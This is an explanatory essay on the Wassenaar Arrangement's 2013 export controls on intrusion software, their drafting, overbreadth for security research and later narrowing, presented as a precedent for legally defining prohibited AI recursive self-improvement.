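# The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software as a precedent for defining prohibited AI self-improvement

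## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and what were its intrusion-software controls meant to stop?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military or security uses. The members agree on common lists, and each requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting a listed item. In December 2013 the group extended its dual-use list to tools connected with "intrusion software", its term for software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or redirect a program. The aim was to restrain the sale of commercial spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Security researchers and companies, especially in the United States, objected that the wording also covered the everyday work of defending computers,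 and the members narrowed it in 2016 and 2017.

People who want to prohibit AI systems from improving AI systems similarly need a definition that covers the dangerous process but not routine machine learning.

### Licences and lists

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells a product abroad. It is not a ban, and the government may well grant the licence (Hinck, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, 2018). In the United States it nearly always does. *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner, 2014), a study of export rules in three countries, reports that the responsible bureau of the US Commerce Department processed 24,782 applications in the fiscal year 2013 and refused 177. These figures cover every kind of item under the bureau's control, not just surveillance tools. For most exporters, then, the burden is the paperwork,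 a wait of up to 90 days, and the risk of wrongly deciding that an item needs no licence, which carried criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines.

"Export" covers emailing software or technical knowledge abroad as well as shipping goods. American rules also count the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so a conversation between two colleagues in the same office can require a licence.

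Wassenaar keeps two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items made for military use, such as tanks and combat aircraft. The dual-use list includes special materials, computers, telecommunications, information security and aerospace. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), an item added to the dual-use list should be a major or key element in building up military capabilities. Members should also consider whether buyers can get the item from non-members, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether another regime already covers it, and whether members can give "a clear and objective specification" of it.

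Most of the later trouble with intrusion software came from the need for a clear specification. For some goods the requirement is not very demanding, because a drafter can set a threshold for something measurable, like the precision of a machine tool. With a program, the drafter often has to describe what it does, and an attacker's program and a defender's program may do the same thing. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identified the possibility of defining the controlled items as one of three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls. (The other two are that states know whom to direct the controls against, and that they can control the transfer of technology at all.)

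### A club without binding force

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western states restricted sales to the Eastern bloc. CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end it, and 33 states, including Russia, launched its successor in 1996. The arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where they had reached agreement. According to its *About Us* page, its controls are not directed against any state or group of states.

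India joined after 2013, bringing the membership to 42. Any member can propose a change to the control lists. Government experts work on the proposals during the year, and a plenary meeting, normally held in Vienna in December, decides on them confidentially and by consensus. Any member can therefore block a new control or a correction to a bad one. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that new categories for emerging technologies have reportedly become harder to agree since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The group still functions, and at the end of 2025 it scheduled its next plenary for December 2026, its thirtieth anniversary year (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025).

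The plenary's decisions take legal effect only through national law. *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), written by the British campaign group Privacy International just after the decision on spyware, shows how unevenly this happens. The European Union wrote the 2010 changes into its own rules only in April 2012. South Africa's law referred to the 2010 edition of the lists, so later additions had no effect there until the reference was updated. Israel is not a member, but its law referred to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new items applied there at once. The status of the dual-use list also varies, as a footnote in the founding document records that Russia and Ukraine view it as a reference list.

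Each government also decides for itself whether to license an individual sale, and it may approve a sale that another member has refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy organisation, describes this as the absence of a "no undercut" rule. For the more sensitive items, a government that approves a sale another member has refused should notify the rest of the group within 60 days, but it does not have to reverse its decision.

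Wassenaar is also limited to governing transfers. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, stresses that it does not cover the development, production, possession or use of an item. A company could write spyware, keep it, and sell it to the police of its own country without an export licence, and the police could use it. A prohibition on AI self-improvement, by contrast, would have to govern development itself, including work that never leaves the laboratory.

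### The spyware scandals of 2011 to 2013

Maurer and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that annual sales of surveillance tools grew from almost nothing in 2001 to about $5 billion in 2011. The trade became a scandal during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings against governments in North Africa and the Middle East. Documents from the fallen regimes became public, and journalists and researchers began to trace which Western companies had supplied these tools to governments such as Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya and Bashar al-Assad's in Syria.

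Korzak names three companies whose products surfaced in this way: Gamma International, Hacking Team and Amesys. Gamma's FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System were spyware in the strict sense. Customers, typically police forces or intelligence agencies, received a package of hardware and software that needed little setup. An operator could use it to infect a chosen person's computer and collect passwords, keystrokes, screenshots, Skype chats, and recordings from the microphone and camera. Maurer and colleagues show from the companies' brochures that both advertised their products' ability to evade detection. Hacking Team said its system bypassed antivirus programs and personal firewalls, and FinFisher's makers claimed to get past 40 antivirus products. The tools also worked on targets abroad. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* mentions reports that the Ethiopian government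 had used European kits to spy on people living in the United States and Britain.

Amesys, a French company, sold Gaddafi's government a system called Eagle, which monitored traffic as it passed through the network, without infecting the target's machine. Human rights organisations took the company to court in France over the equipment, which activists said had enabled the torture of dissidents.

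Governments had few suitable ways to control surveillance exports. Britain required licences for FinFisher under its existing encryption controls, because the product contained encryption. Italy used a clause in EU law to require a licence for a monitoring system bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, after press reports that an Italian firm was installing a monitoring centre there. The EU banned the sale of surveillance equipment to Syria in January 2012 and to Iran that March, but it imposed no comparable ban on sales to other countries already under its embargoes on equipment for internal repression. Maurer and colleagues judged such measures piecemeal and largely ineffective, since a supplier in a country without a control could still make the sale.

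Campaigners therefore wanted a common rule among exporting states. Privacy International and other groups pressed the British government to restrict sales, first under existing law. International controls had fairly broad support among digital rights organisations. In *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, a joint submission with Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and others, Anderson (2014) applauded the United States for acting against the spread of these tools and described their uncontrolled export as a growing threat to human rights.

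### Two proposals, two new items

The controls added in December 2013 apparently began as separate proposals from Britain and France. The British proposal, aimed roughly at tools like FinFisher, became the entry on intrusion software. It originally had a more military heading, "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". "Advanced persistent threat" is security jargon for a long-running, well-resourced break-in. The French proposal covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, roughly the kind Amesys had sold under the name Eagle.

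The French item was narrow and caused little dispute, then or later. It covered a system only if the system met all of a series of conditions, including that it work on a network of national scale, index the content it extracted, and map a person's or group's relationships. Hardly any ordinary network product does all of that. But Maurer and colleagues warned within months that such a narrow item might miss some of the systems that worried people most. The item on intrusion software had no comparable series of conditions, and nearly all of the later controversy concerned it.

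Wassenaar was in some ways an odd place for either control. The group exists to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms, and it does not require members to consider how a buyer treats its own citizens before granting a licence. In its official statement of December 2013, the group therefore justified the new controls by saying that such tools could, under certain conditions, harm international and regional security and stability. "Dual-use" is also a strained label. Bromley and Maletta argue that "single-use" would be more accurate, because makers design these products solely for police and intelligence agencies. Wassenaar did offer a working list that most of the large exporting states already followed, along with at least 22 non-members by Bromley and Maletta's recent count. Privacy International cautiously welcomed the result, but conceded in a statement carried by IFEX, a network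 of free-expression groups, that the controls did not cover everything they could.

### Two ways for a definition to fail

Overbreadth is when a rule's wording covers conduct that its makers did not mean to restrict. For example, a town might ban "vehicles" from a park to keep cars out, but read literally, the ban also covers a child's tricycle. Underreach is when the wording misses conduct that the rule was made to restrict. If a town bans "bicycles" from a footpath to protect pedestrians, people can still ride electric scooters there at twice the speed. Widening the wording to fix underreach risks overbreadth, and narrowing it carries the opposite risk. A single rule can also have both faults.

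During the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, the long fight to loosen American export rules on encryption, critics objected that the rules were too broad because they obstructed people who only wanted to protect their own messages. The fight left many engineers with a lasting distrust of export controls. But when Britain applied encryption controls to the spyware FinFisher, the controls were too narrow, because a vendor could escape them by shortening its encryption keys or removing the encryption.

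Current proposals to ban AI self-improvement run into the same difficulty, because ordinary machine learning often uses software to improve other software. In a hyperparameter search, a program tries many combinations of the settings that must be chosen before training, such as the size of each learning step or the number of layers in the network, and keeps the combination that scores best. Neural architecture search does much the same for the network's design, trying different kinds of layers and connections between them. Automated searches like these are called AutoML, and a student can run a small one overnight. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, including their own successors, and each gain speeds up the next. A law against "software that improves the design or training of an AI system" would make the student an offender. If the law instead banned systems that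 rewrite their own code, a company could still have thousands of AI agents design its next model, since the next model is a different system. The danger comes from the way each round of improvement feeds the next, so an inspector who looked at any single round might see only a search for better settings.

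## How did the 2013 text define what was controlled?

The text that the members adopted in December 2013 defined a class of programs, "intrusion software". It required licences for tools and knowledge connected with that class, but not for intrusion software itself.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists the new definition and three new entries, numbered 4.A.5, 4.D.4 and 4.E.1.c. The 4 is the category for computers, and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software, and E for "technology", the list's word for technical knowledge.

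Much of Category 4 uses numerical thresholds to define what is controlled. Entry 4.A.3.b, for instance, covers digital computers above a certain speed, which the members raised in December 2013 from 3 to 8 "weighted teraflops" (trillions of calculations a second, adjusted for the type of processor). The new entries had no such threshold, so Anderson, in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, described the control on intrusion software as more broadly defined than the controls around it.

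### The definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) reproduces the 2013 wording. A program counted as intrusion software if it met two conditions, one about evasion and one about what the program did.

The evasion condition was that someone had "specially designed or modified" the program to get past a device's defences. The program might avoid detection by "monitoring tools", which watch what happens on a device. The list's examples include antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Alternatively, it might defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for making sure that code runs safely. The list named three:

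- Data Execution Prevention marks areas of memory as holding only data, so that the processor refuses to run anything stored there as a program.
- Address Space Layout Randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to aim.
- Sandboxing confines a program to a closed area, so that a malicious web page, for example, cannot reach the other files on the computer.

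The devices in question included phones and smart meters as well as ordinary computers.

There were also two ways to meet the action condition. Under paragraph (a), the program took data from the device, or changed system or user data. Under paragraph (b), it changed "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside could run. The execution path is the order in which the processor carries out a program's instructions. A document reader, for example, normally opens a file, lays out the text and waits for a click. An attacker who knows of a bug in the reader can write a file that makes the processor jump to the attacker's own instructions, hidden in the file.

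As a logical formula, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the test is:

**Intrusion software = (A ∨ B) ∧ (C ∨ D) ∧ ¬X**

- A: its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools.
- B: its makers specially designed or modified it to defeat protective countermeasures.
- C: it extracts data, or modifies system or user data.
- D: it modifies a program's standard execution path to run external instructions.
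- X: it belongs to one of the excluded kinds of software.

C rules out very little. A word processor modifies user data every time someone saves a letter, and most useful programs do something similar. The definition therefore relied almost entirely on A and B to separate spyware from other software, but neither mentions consent. If a company's own staff write a program to test whether their antivirus product can be fooled, it meets A just as a spy's program would.

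Because C and D are alternatives, a program could be intrusion software without spying on anyone. An exploit that defeats address randomisation and then runs instructions supplied from outside meets B and D, even if those instructions only open the calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attack works.

Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, distinguish exploits, which use a flaw in a system's software to break into it, from malware, which the attacker installs once the exploit has worked. On a literal reading, the Wassenaar definition of "intrusion software" covered both. Anderson disagreed, arguing that exploitation is only a feature of some intrusion software and that officials should not treat exploits alone as meeting the definition. But Anderson acknowledged that researchers' demonstration code may escape a sandbox and then run external instructions,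 which is what B and D describe.

### The exclusions

A note to the definition excluded three kinds of programmers' tools: hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine; debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program to inspect or change it; and reverse-engineering tools, which help to work out how a finished program functions. It also excluded digital rights management software, which restricts the copying of films, games and the like, and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device, such as a stolen laptop.

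All three entries depended on the definition of "intrusion software", so excluding software from the definition also exempted the tools for making and running it from these controls. John King, a British export-control official, confirmed this in a presentation in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017).

The note listed products and did not mention any protected purpose, such as defence or research. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, written soon after the decision, found it unclear why the experts had explicitly exempted debuggers but not security research products. Defensive programs not on the list were subject to the general test, and many met it.

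A vendor can also use an exclusion to avoid the controls, for instance by selling spyware as "asset tracking". Anderson thought this unlikely in the short term, because tracking software implies that the customer owns the device, and an owner should not need to get past the antivirus program on it.

### Why the entries covered tools and not the spyware itself

Entry 4.A.5 covered systems, equipment and components, and 4.D.4 covered software. The two were otherwise nearly identical. Each applied to items that someone had "specially designed or modified" for any of four activities involving intrusion software: generating it, delivering it, operating it or communicating with it. Generation is producing a copy of the intrusion software, perhaps with settings for a particular target. Delivery is getting it onto the target's device. Operation is running it, and communication is sending it commands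 or receiving what it has collected.

Two older, general entries in Category 4 extended the control. Entry 4.E.1.a covered technology for developing, producing or using the listed equipment and software. Entry 4.D.1.a covered software for developing or producing anything listed under 4.A or 4.D, and 4.D includes 4.D.1.a itself. Read literally, it covered the tools for building a spyware operator's console, the tools for building those tools, and so on.

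The drafters had practical reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself. Privacy International, which spoke to experts involved in the drafting, reported that a control on malware would have inhibited researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples. An antivirus company usually needs a copy of a new virus to learn to recognise it, and the copy may well come from another country. King's presentation added that each instance of intrusion software is different, and that any infected device would have been a potential export violation. For example, a tourist could have broken the law by flying home with an infected phone.

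Experts from the negotiations also told Just Security, an American law and policy site, that they wanted to curb systems like FinFisher. They did not want to restrict exploits or rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence on a computer), because security researchers often use these for legitimate purposes. Privacy International concluded that even zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, would remain uncontrolled. An exploit might well be useful for delivering spyware, but an item needed a licence only if its makers had specially designed it for that purpose.

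The European Union still follows this structure. Its entries do not apply to intrusion software itself, according to *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5 of Regulation 2021-821*, a summary of EU guidance by the law firm Akin Gump.

Just Security accepted the negotiators' intentions but doubted that the wording achieved them. A security auditor may have a rootkit and a tool that installs it, which could be a single line of code. It is hard to say whether that line is a separate delivery tool, which needs a licence, or part of the rootkit, which does not. An exploit that breaks into a phone and places spyware on it is similarly hard to classify. One official could class it as intrusion software, which needs no licence, and another as software for delivering intrusion software, which does. Anderson answered that an exploit is not itself the delivery mechanism.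 This is a sensible way to apply the entries, but their text does not make that distinction.

### "Specially designed"

The phrase "specially designed or modified" appears both in the definition and in the entries on tools, so an exporter had to apply it twice. A console needed a licence if its makers had specially designed it to work with a program that was itself specially designed to evade defences. This excluded general-purpose products, such as the ordinary servers and USB sticks that customers may use to run and carry spyware, because nobody designed them for that purpose. The words "or modified" brought some general-purpose products back in, such as a standard laptop that a vendor had adapted to infect other machines.

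What was controlled therefore depended on how officials read "specially designed", which the Wassenaar list does not define. The list puts its defined terms in double quotation marks, and all other words, including the unquoted "specially designed", have their dictionary meaning. Anderson mistakenly called it a defined term covering items with properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting the description in the control, but that language comes from the list's definition of "required". Privacy International noted that most countries had no definition either, and that the phrase had caused considerable confusion among exporters and governments. When an exporter asked for a ruling, British officials considered what the product was originally designed to do. The United States ran an online platform just to help companies decide whether an item was specially designed.

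### The technology clause

Entry 4.E.1.c, the technology clause, controlled "technology" for the "development" of "intrusion software". The text defines all three terms, the first two broadly. Technology is specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, including plans, manuals, formulae and "technical assistance" such as training, consulting and working knowledge. Development means every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing.

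The technology clause applied directly to intrusion software, which the text did not otherwise control. Technology entries usually accompany a control on the product, so that a state that controls a machine also controls the knowledge needed to build it. Under the 2013 text, a researcher could send a colleague abroad a working exploit without a licence, but might need one to explain how to write it.

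The clause therefore worked against the purpose of the two-step structure. The drafters wanted to let researchers exchange samples, but a sample is of limited use without an explanation. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, agreed with the drafters' aim of leaving malware samples free. But they argued that researchers now communicate by exchanging recipes, tools and frameworks that automatically find flaws and generate exploits. The entries on tools and technology covered these.

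The technology clause also made the dispute over whether an exploit is intrusion software matter in practice. If an exploit is intrusion software, the exploit itself is not controlled, but the knowledge of how to write it needs a licence. Anderson argued that it is not, in which case the clause does not apply to that knowledge.

Governments read the clause differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the draft American rule, stated that the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. King's 2017 presentation, given when the clause still had its original wording, listed bug bounty reports as not controlled. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products, and these reports often contain this kind of research.

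The American guidance was unclear about the same distinction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared two of the bureau's published answers to exporters (EFF 2015). Under the first, a researcher needed no licence to send a software company code that exploits a flaw in its product. Under the second, information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery was controlled. EFF could not see how a researcher could submit working code under the first answer without breaking the rule in the second.

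The technology clause might have been narrower if it had used the word "required". The Wassenaar list defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. For a fast computer, this would include knowledge of how to push its speed above the limit, but not how to build the case. Entry 4.E.1.a incorporates this restriction by referring to the list's General Technology Note, but the technology clause neither refers to the note nor contains the word.

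The draft American rule added "required" to its version of the clause. This would have exempted general programming lessons, but probably little security research. The knowledge peculiarly responsible for defeating address randomisation, for example, is also what a defender needs to strengthen it.

The technology clause covered development but not production or use, which made it narrower in that respect than most technology clauses. Anderson inferred that it would not cover user training or support after a sale. These could still fall under 4.E.1.a, however, which covered technology for the use of a listed console and exempted only the minimum a customer needed to install, run and maintain a product whose export the government had already approved.

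### Exemptions for published, retail and scientific material

Two notes at the front of the dual-use list limited the new entries, along with most others. The General Technology Note exempted technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. The General Software Note also exempted software in the public domain. Material is "in the public domain" in this sense if anyone who receives it may pass it on freely, even if someone still owns the copyright. Open-source software therefore qualifies, so Anderson concluded that the controls did not cover Metasploit, an open-source program for penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks).

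Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to serve a practical purpose. Developing a general theory of how attackers can hijack programs might qualify. Searching for a flaw in one company's browser so that the company can fix it is harder to fit under this definition, because its purpose is practical. If the researcher keeps the flaw secret until the fix is ready, the public-domain exemption does not apply either.

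The General Software Note also exempted software offered to the public from stock without restriction, if users could install it without substantial help. This removed much cheap spyware from the controls. Anderson compared Blackshades, which cost $40 for unlimited use, with FinFisher, which cost at least €1,170 per target device and was sold, its makers said, only to government agencies. Attackers linked to governments had used Blackshades and a similar product, DarkComet, against dissidents. The exemption applied to both, although their buyers were doing the same thing as FinFisher's customers. Anderson thought governments could pursue the sellers under other laws, such as those against distributing interception devices.

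### A spyware suite, part by part

Anderson used FinFisher's and Hacking Team's catalogues and manuals to work out which of their products fell under which entry. The table shows the results for FinFisher's main products.

| Part | What it does | Position under the 2013 text |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy, the implant | Sits on the target's device and collects data | Intrusion software, so no licence |
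| FinFly ISP, an infection tool | Sits at an internet provider and inserts the implant into files as people download them | 4.A.5 (delivery) |
| FinUSB, an infection tool | Infects a computer that the operator can physically reach | 4.A.5 (delivery) |
| FinFly Web, an infection tool | Creates fake websites that offer the implant as an update | 4.D.4 (delivery) |
| FinSpy Agent, the operator's console | Lists targets, configures implants and displays what they collect | 4.D.4 (all four activities) |
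| FinSpy Master, Proxy and Relay | Gather the data and disguise where it is going | 4.D.4 (communication) |

FinFisher's implant meets the definition. Its makers designed it to evade antivirus products (A), and it copies messages and files (C). None of the exclusions applies, including the one for software that users install to find a lost device. But no entry covers intrusion software itself, so the implant needs no licence, even though FinFisher charged its customers for each device they infected.

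FinFly ISP shows why the entries include the word "modified". Vendors often build such infection tools from standard server equipment, which alone needs no licence under these entries. A server that the company has adapted to deliver the implant falls under 4.A.5. FinFly Web does a similar job but falls under 4.D.4, because the company supplies it as an application rather than a device.

The console falls under 4.D.4 because its makers built it to create and direct implants. If the company sold the servers behind it as hardware, they would come under 4.A.5 instead. The retail exemption covers none of these products, because the company sells only to governments and its customers depend on its help.

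That help may need its own licence. In June 2010 FinFisher's makers and a partner company, Dreamlab, negotiated a contract to install FinFly ISP in Oman. It included 45 billable days of work by Dreamlab, including network analysis, installation and training on site. Anderson would apply the technology clause to consulting before such an installation, because the definition of development includes "integration design". Since the work concerned the infection tool rather than the implant, 4.E.1.a seems the better fit.

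The company could therefore email the implant to the police force without a licence. But it would need licences to export the console and servers, without which the police could not direct the implant or read what it collected. It would also need a licence if one of its engineers explained to the police how to write their own implant, unless the explanation was already public.

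## Which ordinary security work did the wording cover?

The 2013 text covered commercial penetration-testing tools and, on a plain reading, the sandboxes in which antivirus companies run captured malware. It probably did not cover ordinary firewalls or programming libraries, although some critics thought it did. Whether it covered programs that write exploits automatically, or private reports of a flaw to a foreign software company, depended on whether an exploit counted as intrusion software.

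### Techniques and their uses

Bratus and colleagues, four security researchers, argued in detail in October 2014 that the definition of intrusion software was too broad. They supported the aim of protecting dissidents, but said the definition "makes the mistake of equating techniques" with just one of their uses. They said changing another program's execution path is as basic to software engineering as saws and hammers are to carpentry.

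The Firefox web browser, for example, lets users install add-ons, which mix outside instructions into the browser's own. On a literal reading of the wording, every add-on changes Firefox's "standard execution path". Bratus and colleagues therefore took "standard" to mean what a program's developers expect. On that reading, add-ons are not covered, because Firefox's developers provided for them, but software that changes another company's program in ways that company never planned still is. Security products often make such changes, because users may need protection before the program's maker supplies it.

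In their view, the exclusions did not solve the problem because the exclusions name finished products, while engineers also build and share components. For example, a debugger contains a component that interrupts a running program and makes it run the debugger's instructions. Someone who develops only that component, without the screens and menus, might fail to persuade a judge that it is a "debugger".

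### Detours and BlackICE

Detours is a Microsoft library of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. It rewrites a program's functions in memory so that calls to them go first to code the programmer has supplied, a technique called hooking. Programmers use hooking to monitor, debug and speed up software, and to repair flaws in old programs that have no update mechanism. Malware writers also use Detours, commonly to attach malicious code to an existing program.

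Bratus and colleagues thought that Detours fitted both the definition of intrusion software and the description of a controlled tool, because it changes execution paths and includes software that manages and automates the changes. Changing execution paths does meet one part of the definition, but a program also had to meet the evasion condition, and nothing in their description of Detours shows that Microsoft designed it to evade or defeat a device's defences.

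They did argue that "defeat" could mean almost anything. For instance, software that repairs a server without shutting it down must search the memory for the parts that address randomisation has moved, and in that sense it defeats the randomisation. This argument has some force for a tool that only finds the moved parts, but it is weaker for a general-purpose library such as Detours. Detours is not clearly a debugger, so the exclusions may not have applied to it, but the exemption for retail and public-domain software would have applied if anyone could obtain it without restriction. The better reading is that the text did not cover Detours.

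In comments to the US government, Bratus (2015) classed the core of BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, as intrusion software and its installer as a controlled delivery tool. The installer patched the core of the operating system to divert it to the firewall's own instructions, which made BlackICE easy to install and helped it succeed. Microsoft had not planned for this, so BlackICE changed the "standard execution path" even on the narrower reading of "standard".

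Anderson listed BlackICE as outside the definition, which seems right because BlackICE, like Detours, does not appear to meet the evasion condition. When the firewall appeared in the late 1990s, Windows had neither Data Execution Prevention nor address randomisation for it to defeat. Anderson described it only as personal security software, which is not a sufficient reason because none of the exclusions mentions security software.

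The wording probably did not cover the original BlackICE, but it might cover a similar firewall added to a locked phone today. The developer would have to get past the phone's sandboxing, which the text names as a protective countermeasure, and then change how the phone's software runs. The product would meet both conditions, and no exclusion would apply.

### Antivirus products and malware sandboxes

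Endpoint security products, such as antivirus programs, run on the devices they protect. American officials said in 2015 that the controls did not cover these products, but gave inconsistent reasons. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* quotes one version of the answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau accepted that antivirus programs and automatic updaters may take steps to defeat protective countermeasures, but said these programs do not generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.

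Export Law Blog welcomed the result but called the reasoning nonsense. It gave the example of Google Chrome's automatic updater, which bypasses the operating system's requirement that a user approve new software. If the updater is intrusion software, then the other code in Chrome that delivers or starts it would be software specially designed to deliver intrusion software, and Chrome would need a licence.

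The version of the answer that Bratus quoted in July 2015 instead stated that updaters do not defeat safeguards, and that the definition explicitly excludes antivirus software as a monitoring tool. The second claim is wrong. The definition mentions antivirus products only as an example of what intrusion software evades, and the note on exclusions does not list them. An ordinary antivirus program is probably outside the definition anyway, because its makers do not design it to evade monitoring tools, and malware, which it may hide from, is not one.

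It is harder to argue that malware sandboxes fall outside the controls. An antivirus company runs a captured program in a closed environment and communicates with it to see what it does and which servers it contacts. Bratus noted that most antivirus engines contain such a sandbox, as does an appliance sold by the security company FireEye. On a plain reading, a sandbox is specially designed for the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it, so entry 4.D.4 covers it. A sandbox appliance falls under 4.A.5.

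The exclusion for hypervisors does not exempt a sandbox built on one, because the malware running inside the hypervisor is still intrusion software. The General Software Note exempted open-source sandboxes as public-domain software, but it could not exempt a hardware appliance because it applied only to software. The entry does not limit "operation" to operation against a target, though an official might have read it that way.

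Bratus found the same difficulty with security contests and training courses, whose organisers supply deliberately weak programs for participants to attack. The participants' answers defeat the programs' protections and run instructions, so they may count as intrusion software, and the system that receives and runs them may count as a controlled tool. BIS said it knew of no defensive products, apart from penetration-testing tools, that its draft rule would cover.

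### Penetration-testing tools

A typical commercial penetration-testing tool delivers exploits to the client's machines, installs a small program on those it gets into, and gives the tester a console to direct that program. These are the activities 4.D.4 lists, and no exclusion applies.

Governments agreed that the wording covered penetration-testing software. In the Wassenaar Arrangement presentation of 2017, King listed penetration-testing software and malware kits for law enforcement as examples of controlled items. The draft American rule also named such products, according to the law firm Steptoe. The United States already controlled some of them as encryption items, according to the Federal Register notice (2015). BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) still describe much testing software as specially designed to deliver and command intrusion software.

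The exemption for retail and public-domain software covered Metasploit and other open-source tools, but not necessarily commercial ones. Anderson observed that vendors of commercial tools may sell only to security professionals in order to limit misuse. A vendor that did this was no longer selling "without restriction", so it lost the exemption and needed an export licence that it could have avoided by selling to anyone.

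Bratus quotes an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies. An American company has bought Canvas, a commercial testing tool, and an administrator at its foreign subsidiary wants to check whether a newly disclosed flaw affects any of the 3,000 devices on the local network. Under the draft American rule, headquarters would need a licence to send the tool to the subsidiary. It could instead run the tool from the United States, but would probably have to loosen some of the subsidiary's defences to let the test traffic in. British guidance from 2015 also required licences for transfers within an international company, according to Tom Cross, a security executive interviewed for iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*.

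### Programs that write exploits

Large programs contain far more bugs than their makers can fix at once, and attackers can exploit only some of them. The simplest tool for finding bugs is a fuzzer, which feeds malformed data to a program and records what makes it crash. Early fuzzers produced more crashes than experts could examine and did not indicate which ones mattered.

Automatic exploit generation helps developers decide which bugs to fix first. The tool takes a bug and tries to produce an attack that works despite safeguards such as address randomisation. If it succeeds, the attack proves that the bug is exploitable, and the developer knows to make fixing it a priority. Bratus and colleagues explain that the method grew out of program verification. A verifier normally tries to prove that a program always meets some safety requirement, whereas an exploit generator searches for a path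 through the program on which an attack succeeds.

Bratus and colleagues thought the controls covered both kinds of tool. They argued that fuzzers were covered because finding a bug is a crucial step in the development of intrusion software. But the software entry, 4.D.4, covered software for the "generation" of intrusion software, and the word "development" appeared only in the technology clause, which concerns knowledge. A fuzzer that stops at a crash is therefore outside the software entry. Anderson reached the same result by classing fuzzers as debuggers. That is less convincing, because the exclusion for debuggers only keeps them from counting as intrusion software and does not address tools that help create it.

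A program that goes on to write a working exploit is much closer to "generation". Whether 4.D.4 covers it depends on two disputed points, whether an exploit is intrusion software, which Anderson denied, and whether "generation" includes inventing a new attack or only producing copies of an existing one for particular targets. In joint comments on the draft American rule, EFF (2015) asked for guidance on "generation" that would exclude certain development tools from the controls.

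Exemptions would have protected such a tool mainly in its early stages. A university group that publishes its prototype puts it in the public domain. According to Bratus and colleagues, startups then make the tools fast and reliable enough for real software. A startup usually protects its investment with confidentiality agreements, so the public-domain exemption no longer applies. The exemption for basic scientific research would not help either, because it covers technology, not software.

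### An unpublished flaw reported abroad

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in control software made by a German company. The researcher sends the company a working exploit and an explanation of how it works, and both keep the matter secret until customers have installed a patch. The exploit needs no licence, and the secrecy rules out the public-domain exemption, so the only question is whether the explanation falls under the technology clause.

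In answers that Bratus reproduces, BIS tried to separate an account of a flaw and its causes from the information needed to create an exploit that "can reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures" and extract information. Only the second kind was controlled. When someone asked about private disclosure to a foreign company, the bureau replied that information accompanying the exploit might be controlled.

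Bratus objected that the wording controlled the information software companies need most. Companies give low priority to flaws that existing safeguards keep attackers from exploiting, so they need to know whether an attacker can get past those safeguards and how. A company that receives only a sample exploit may write a fix that blocks the sample but leaves the underlying flaw in place.

The British guidance of 2015 set a different test. iTnews reports that research explaining how to defeat countermeasures and run external instructions was likely to be exempt only if the only outcome it described was launching a calculator. Cross replied that launching the calculator is running external instructions, so officials had no clear way to separate the two. King's later assurance about bug bounty reports did not include this condition, and Privacy International had likewise concluded that reporting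 a flaw needed no licence. The members later added an exemption for vulnerability disclosure to the list, and BIS now answers "No" to the question about foreign companies.

### How controlling tools widened the rule

Bratus and colleagues thought that controlling the tools instead of intrusion software itself created more problems than it solved, because people use automation to make all software. Early programmers wrote out a machine's basic commands by hand. Later programmers wrote in more convenient languages, and compilers produced the commands for them. Engineers in every branch of computing repeat this process when they write a function by hand, put it in a library for others to reuse, and then build a tool that produces it automatically.

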